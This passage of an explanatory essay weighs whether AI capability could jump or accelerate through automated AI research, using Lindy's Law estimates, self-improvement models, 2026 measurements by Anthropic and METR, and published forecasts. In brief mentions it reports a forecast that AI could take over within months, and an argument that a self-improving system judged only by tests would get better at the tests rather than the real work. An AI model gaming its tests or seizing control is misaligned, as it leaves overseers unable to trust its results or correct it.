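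AI Impacts replies in its assessment that people can already combine the machine's strengths with their own. A driver can benefit from a computer's skill at navigation without waiting for a self-driving car. A scientist can use a model's knowledge now and supply the missing ability herself, so part of the gain comes early. But this doesn't work for every strength. A computer that thinks a thousand times faster than its human partner has to wait whenever it needs her judgement, and adding the missing ability would remove the wait.

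If an AI's speed stays the same, its research output can jump only if its success rate does. Suppose a person completes one research project a year and half of them succeed, which gives 0.5 successes a year. An AI that works 50 times as fast but succeeds only 1% of the time would also have 0.5. If a crude version of the missing ability raised its success rate to 5%, it would have 2.5 successes a year, and at 50% it would have 25.

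Because the AI is already faster than people, the total gain is enormous and takes its output far past the human level. But output jumps only if the success rate jumps. If developers need five years to raise the rate from 1% to 50%, output rises over five years. The argument is therefore good evidence that progress wouldn't pause at human ability, but much weaker evidence that the rise would take days. It also assumes that someone can tell the successes from the failures with little effort, which is often not true in research.

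### When the next discovery might come

Alexander's essay estimates the waiting time with Lindy's Law, which takes a thing's age as a guide to how much longer it will last. The rule follows from an assumption about the present moment. Suppose *T* years have passed since the last discovery of a certain size, and we are at a random point in the gap before the next one. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next discovery comes within *t* years if that fraction is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the probability of this is

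1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

With *T* = 9 for the transformer, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The essay also lists other milestones, and the chance depends greatly on which milestone resembles the missing discovery.

| Last comparable discovery | *T* in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
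| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

People recognised these milestones in hindsight, so a discovery from 2024 or 2025 might turn out to be as important as the transformer, which would make *T* smaller than it seems. The waits are also very uneven, with 43 years between the second and third milestones and only seven between the third and fourth. The day after a discovery, *T* is almost zero, so the rule absurdly implies that another discovery of the same size should follow almost at once.

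Alexander expects the true wait to be shorter than the rule implies. Good ideas may get harder to find, but growing fields attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects have usually cancelled out. But the number of AI researchers has recently grown extraordinarily fast. He may be right, though more people working on language models doesn't necessarily mean more people looking for a replacement.

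The next discovery of the right size may not supply the missing ability. Suppose such discoveries come at random but average one every nine years. The chance of at least one within three years is then about 28%, close to Alexander's figure. If only one in three supplies the missing ability, the chance of getting that ability within three years drops to about 11%.

Needing several discoveries matters even more. At the same average rate, the chance of two or more is under 5% within three years and about 26% within nine. If a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks, we can infer little from the time since the transformer about how long it will take to find them all. But each idea might be smaller than the transformer, and different groups could find them at the same time.

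Alexander's estimate is of limited use as a forecast, because a reader who accepts the formula can still get a 25% chance either within eight months or within 20 years.

### Whether trends can give warning

B3 would be more convincing if past changes of method had made benchmark trends useless. The bend of 2024 provides a test. Before it, Epoch AI's index rose by about eight points a year. Extending that pace from GPT-4's score in March 2023 would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's level in about May 2028. Astra reached it in September 2026, about 20 months earlier than forecast. That is a serious error for anyone making plans, but the trend was still informative.

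Some true jumps were also predictable for people who watched more than the current record. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be extremely fast to go far. Crossing even the shortest stretch of the Atlantic requires a speed of about 7,000 knots. In the 1950s rocket speeds were rising more quickly than aeroplane speeds, and Grace points out that anyone who followed both, rather than aeroplanes alone, could have predicted a jump in the speed of delivering weapons across the ocean.

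The equivalent in AI would be to track alternative methods while they are still worse than the leading models. If a small system could learn a new job from a few examples, and got better at this every year, that could be a warning long before the system topped a general benchmark. So if the discovery comes from an alternative method, B3 is true of trends in the leading scores but not of every trend.

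This kind of warning depends on developers publishing their intermediate results. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten concedes that AlphaGo's progress may have looked continuous to the team that built it, although it looked sudden to everyone else. He objects that people can always find a measure afterwards on which progress was smooth, which doesn't help those who couldn't see that measure at the time. Outsiders were in a similar position with the mathematics results of October 2026, which came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

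## Whether automated AI research joins the two routes

The two routes would join if AI could do AI research. Steady task-by-task progress would then only have to automate the tasks of one occupation, AI research. The automated researchers could help automate the remaining tasks and make any discovery that was still missing.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a recent version, in which AI first gets good enough at programming and research to automate its own development. Within months it produces its own practice material and a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. It then learns other fields quickly, and it can transform the world less than a year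 after automating its own improvement. Sceptics think such a learning algorithm is one of the things present methods lack, so in this scenario B1 is true and change is still rapid.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports on a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models today, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They are uncertain whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could each prevent it.

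The combined view can also be circular. If AI can't do good research without the missing ability, it can't do the research that would supply it. This problem goes away if AI can work out how to produce the ability without having it, just as people designed aeroplanes without being able to fly. It also goes away if human researchers provide the missing judgement while AI does the rest, but then people still limit the pace of research.

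### The tasks in AI research

AI research involves writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try next and judging the results. AI has advanced furthest in writing code. The blog desty, summarising a report by Anthropic, describes a test in which a model has to make a program run faster. The speed-up that Anthropic's models achieved rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in a year, while a skilled person manages about 4-fold. That doesn't make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times cheaper, since its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste.

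AI systems are nearly as advanced at running known experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic showed its models real research sessions up to a point where the researcher had to decide what to do, then compared the models' choices with the researcher's. The models' choice was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026. But Anthropic picked points at which the researcher's choice had led to a detour, so the models were compared with researchers' poorer decisions.

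Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested all four tasks together. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the models couldn't have seen the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

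The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. Both papers still got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dismissed their hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

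They also sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. So AI could recognise weak work, but the agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats and failed to improve the research itself.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written what they were reading. Blind reviewing has its own problems, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same faults. Companies have since released stronger models, which the researchers had not yet tested.

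An AI company may not need its agents to write conference papers. If much of the progress in algorithms comes from small changes that add up, as Genewein and colleagues think, agents that are good only at engineering can still contribute a lot. The case studies are therefore stronger evidence against automated discovery than against agents speeding up the existing trend.

### When progress feeds on itself

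Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Let *r* be the number of times software capability (what AI can do with a fixed amount of computing) doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. If the effort available each month grows in step with capability, it has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling takes

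2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. At *r* = 2, this is 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take a little over three years. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and ten take more than 50 years. At *r* = 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table shows the value of *r* each would imply if effort tripled every year.

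| Yearly gain from better algorithms | What the estimate covers | *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 0.70 |

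These estimates fall on both sides of the boundary. Research effort may also have recently grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that computing counts as research effort, *r* is lower than the table suggests.

The formula applies once AI does the research by itself. While people still do much of it, the loop depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues find that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. With *r* = 1, each point must therefore add about 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs.

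They estimate that the actual figure has been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that research labour sped up by a factor of about 1.55, which would be less than 3% a point.

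If that guess is right, the loop would have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* gives a similar figure of five to ten times. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the engineers' estimate would exceed it. The return is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

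The speed of the loop also depends on how long a better model takes to make research faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this delay. If each round makes research 20% faster, a company that completes a round every three months roughly doubles its research speed in a year, while one that needs a year for each round gains only 20%.

### How much computing power limits the loop

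Automated researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for their thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments are essential, a million new automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that means labour contributes a third of research effort and experiments contribute the rest, doubling the labour without adding chips raises effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), and each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/3) times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 3, which is higher than any value in the table.

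This may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms can let the same chips run more experiments. Nobody has a good measurement of how well extra thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it from company data, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, as the difference between small and large models in the table suggests. In the extreme case, new ideas would stop helping if the supply of chips stopped growing. But companies may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models, and they might look for other kinds if chips ran short.

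Even if *r* is below 1 and the loop can't sustain itself, automation could produce a dramatic year or two of progress before it slows down again. If research effort has tripled every year, all the effort so far equals about eleven months' work at the current rate. Going from a few thousand researchers to a million would be roughly a 300-fold increase. If every AI researcher were as good as a human one, a year of work at that level would multiply total effort by about 330, which is as much as five ordinary years of tripling. If labour contributes only a third of the effort, that year would be worth about two ordinary years.

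Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This adds another loop, but a slower one, because factories and data centres take time to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completed the work with only general direction from people. The figure in March was 1%, according to InfoCom. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that regularly completes tasks that would take its staff days. But by OpenAI's own estimates, its agents in October still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours.

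Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up by an equally large amount. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic concluded that AI had made the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for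 automated research.

METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is uncertain too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

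Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures work that is easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

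If AI makes research twice as fast but later improvements add nothing more, progress is faster but doesn't keep accelerating as it would in a self-sustaining loop. A better sign of such a loop would be a speed-up that keeps growing as the models improve. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up did rise over the autumn, from a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9. But METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included unreleased models, so the series doesn't cleanly measure change over time.

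### The missing acceleration

Naam argued in September 2026 that the rate of AI progress showed no sign of increasing. He thought that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that, because of diminishing returns, each further gain would require much more money and computing. Todd had reached a similar view in May. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he argued that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

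METR's data weaken the first part of Naam's argument. As Zvi concedes, someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from a jump with Mythos, the pace hadn't changed. The unreleased models make that hard to argue about Anthropic, though less so about the field as a whole, where METR's figure was 1.4. The data don't affect Naam's point about diminishing returns, because progress can be twice as fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. He also expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. He disagrees with the combined view about whether the process will run away.

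### Better at tests or better in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI system improving itself inside a data centre could check its progress only with tests. It would therefore get better at the tests, but perhaps not at the work they were meant to represent.

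Reed argues that models need practice. They are good at programming because the internet contains actual programs, but for most other occupations it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a system that can learn from a few examples needs some, and he thinks that for many tasks there are none.

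Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. The automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated job resembled a real one. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the information the researchers would need doesn't exist yet, since nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. Reed concludes that AI will have to gain experience in ordinary businesses, slowly and expensively, before it becomes superintelligent at most things.

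One reply is that the automated researchers could invent a system that learns on the job, then send it out to practise. Reed asks how they would recognise a good learning method without testing it on varied real problems. The researchers could keep some fields out of training and measure how quickly each method learned them, much as ARC-AGI-3 does with unfamiliar games. This test would be imperfect, but it would directly measure the ability to learn. Cunningham and colleagues also think that a narrow system might discover a way to update its parameters during use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

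AI companies already sell their models to businesses, so they can get some of the experience Reed has in mind if customers agree to share it. So his argument is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent barrier.

Cunningham and colleagues' model shows what such a delay might look like. Its feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could advance very fast at programming, mathematics and other easily checked work while the rest of the economy changed slowly. By Karnofsky's definition, this might still be transformative if the fast-moving fields included a technology powerful enough to drive the transition.

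### Improving old methods and discovering new ones

In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus objects that AGI will require new ideas, and that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. Cunningham and colleagues take a similar worry seriously, since they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of network.

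Uneven help of this sort would speed up progress only briefly, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would become the bottleneck. Improvements also run out as a method nears its limit. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast by using them better.

Faster coding can still bring a discovery forward. Suppose a company's researchers have 100 ideas a year and time to test 20. If AI lets them test 60, they work through the same ideas three times as fast and reach a valuable one sooner. This gain ends when they can test all 100, after which they need more or better ideas. The gain is also smaller if an idea shows its value only in an expensive training run, as some past breakthroughs did.

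Dwarkesh Patel, who had emphasised how poorly models learn on the job, is now more optimistic about automated research. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, where great persistence can produce many results that nobody had bothered to look for. Patel says that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

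The comparison is plausible for research that can be tested quickly on small models. It is weaker for a new basic design, because a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while testing a design at full scale may be very expensive. Kirgis and colleagues' results also suggest that persistence isn't enough. Their agents finished with some hours and more than half of their model budget left, but had kept adding caveats to experiments that weren't working.

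### Forecasts with and without the loop

People who expect automated research to speed itself up give much earlier dates than broad panels of experts. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence soon after AI automates programming. According to Reed, about a year passes in the scenario between full automation of coding and systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

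The project moved its forecasts to earlier dates after METR's report in November 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that the project's estimate is at least 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for gradual change in his debate with Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

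| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot study | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% chance |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | The same | 8% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median year 2050 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
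| Zvi | November 2026 | AI able to automate AI research fully in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts are about different events. An AI system could build its successor and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding test for AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who accepts Reed's argument could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI, by that definition, decades later. AGI would follow much sooner if automated research quickly supplied the missing abilities, as others expect.

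METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked participants about the loop more directly, and they thought a threefold acceleration unlikely by 2029. If Anthropic's index tracks the logarithm of effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for the public version, a 1.9-fold speed-up is nearly halfway from the old pace to triple that pace, with more than two years left. But METR found only a 1.4-fold speed-up when it included all developers, and nobody knows whether the speed-up will last.

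The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts before OpenAI announced its research intern and before METR published anything from inside Anthropic. A new survey could show how much of the disagreement comes from when the experts were surveyed and how much from different views of the loop.
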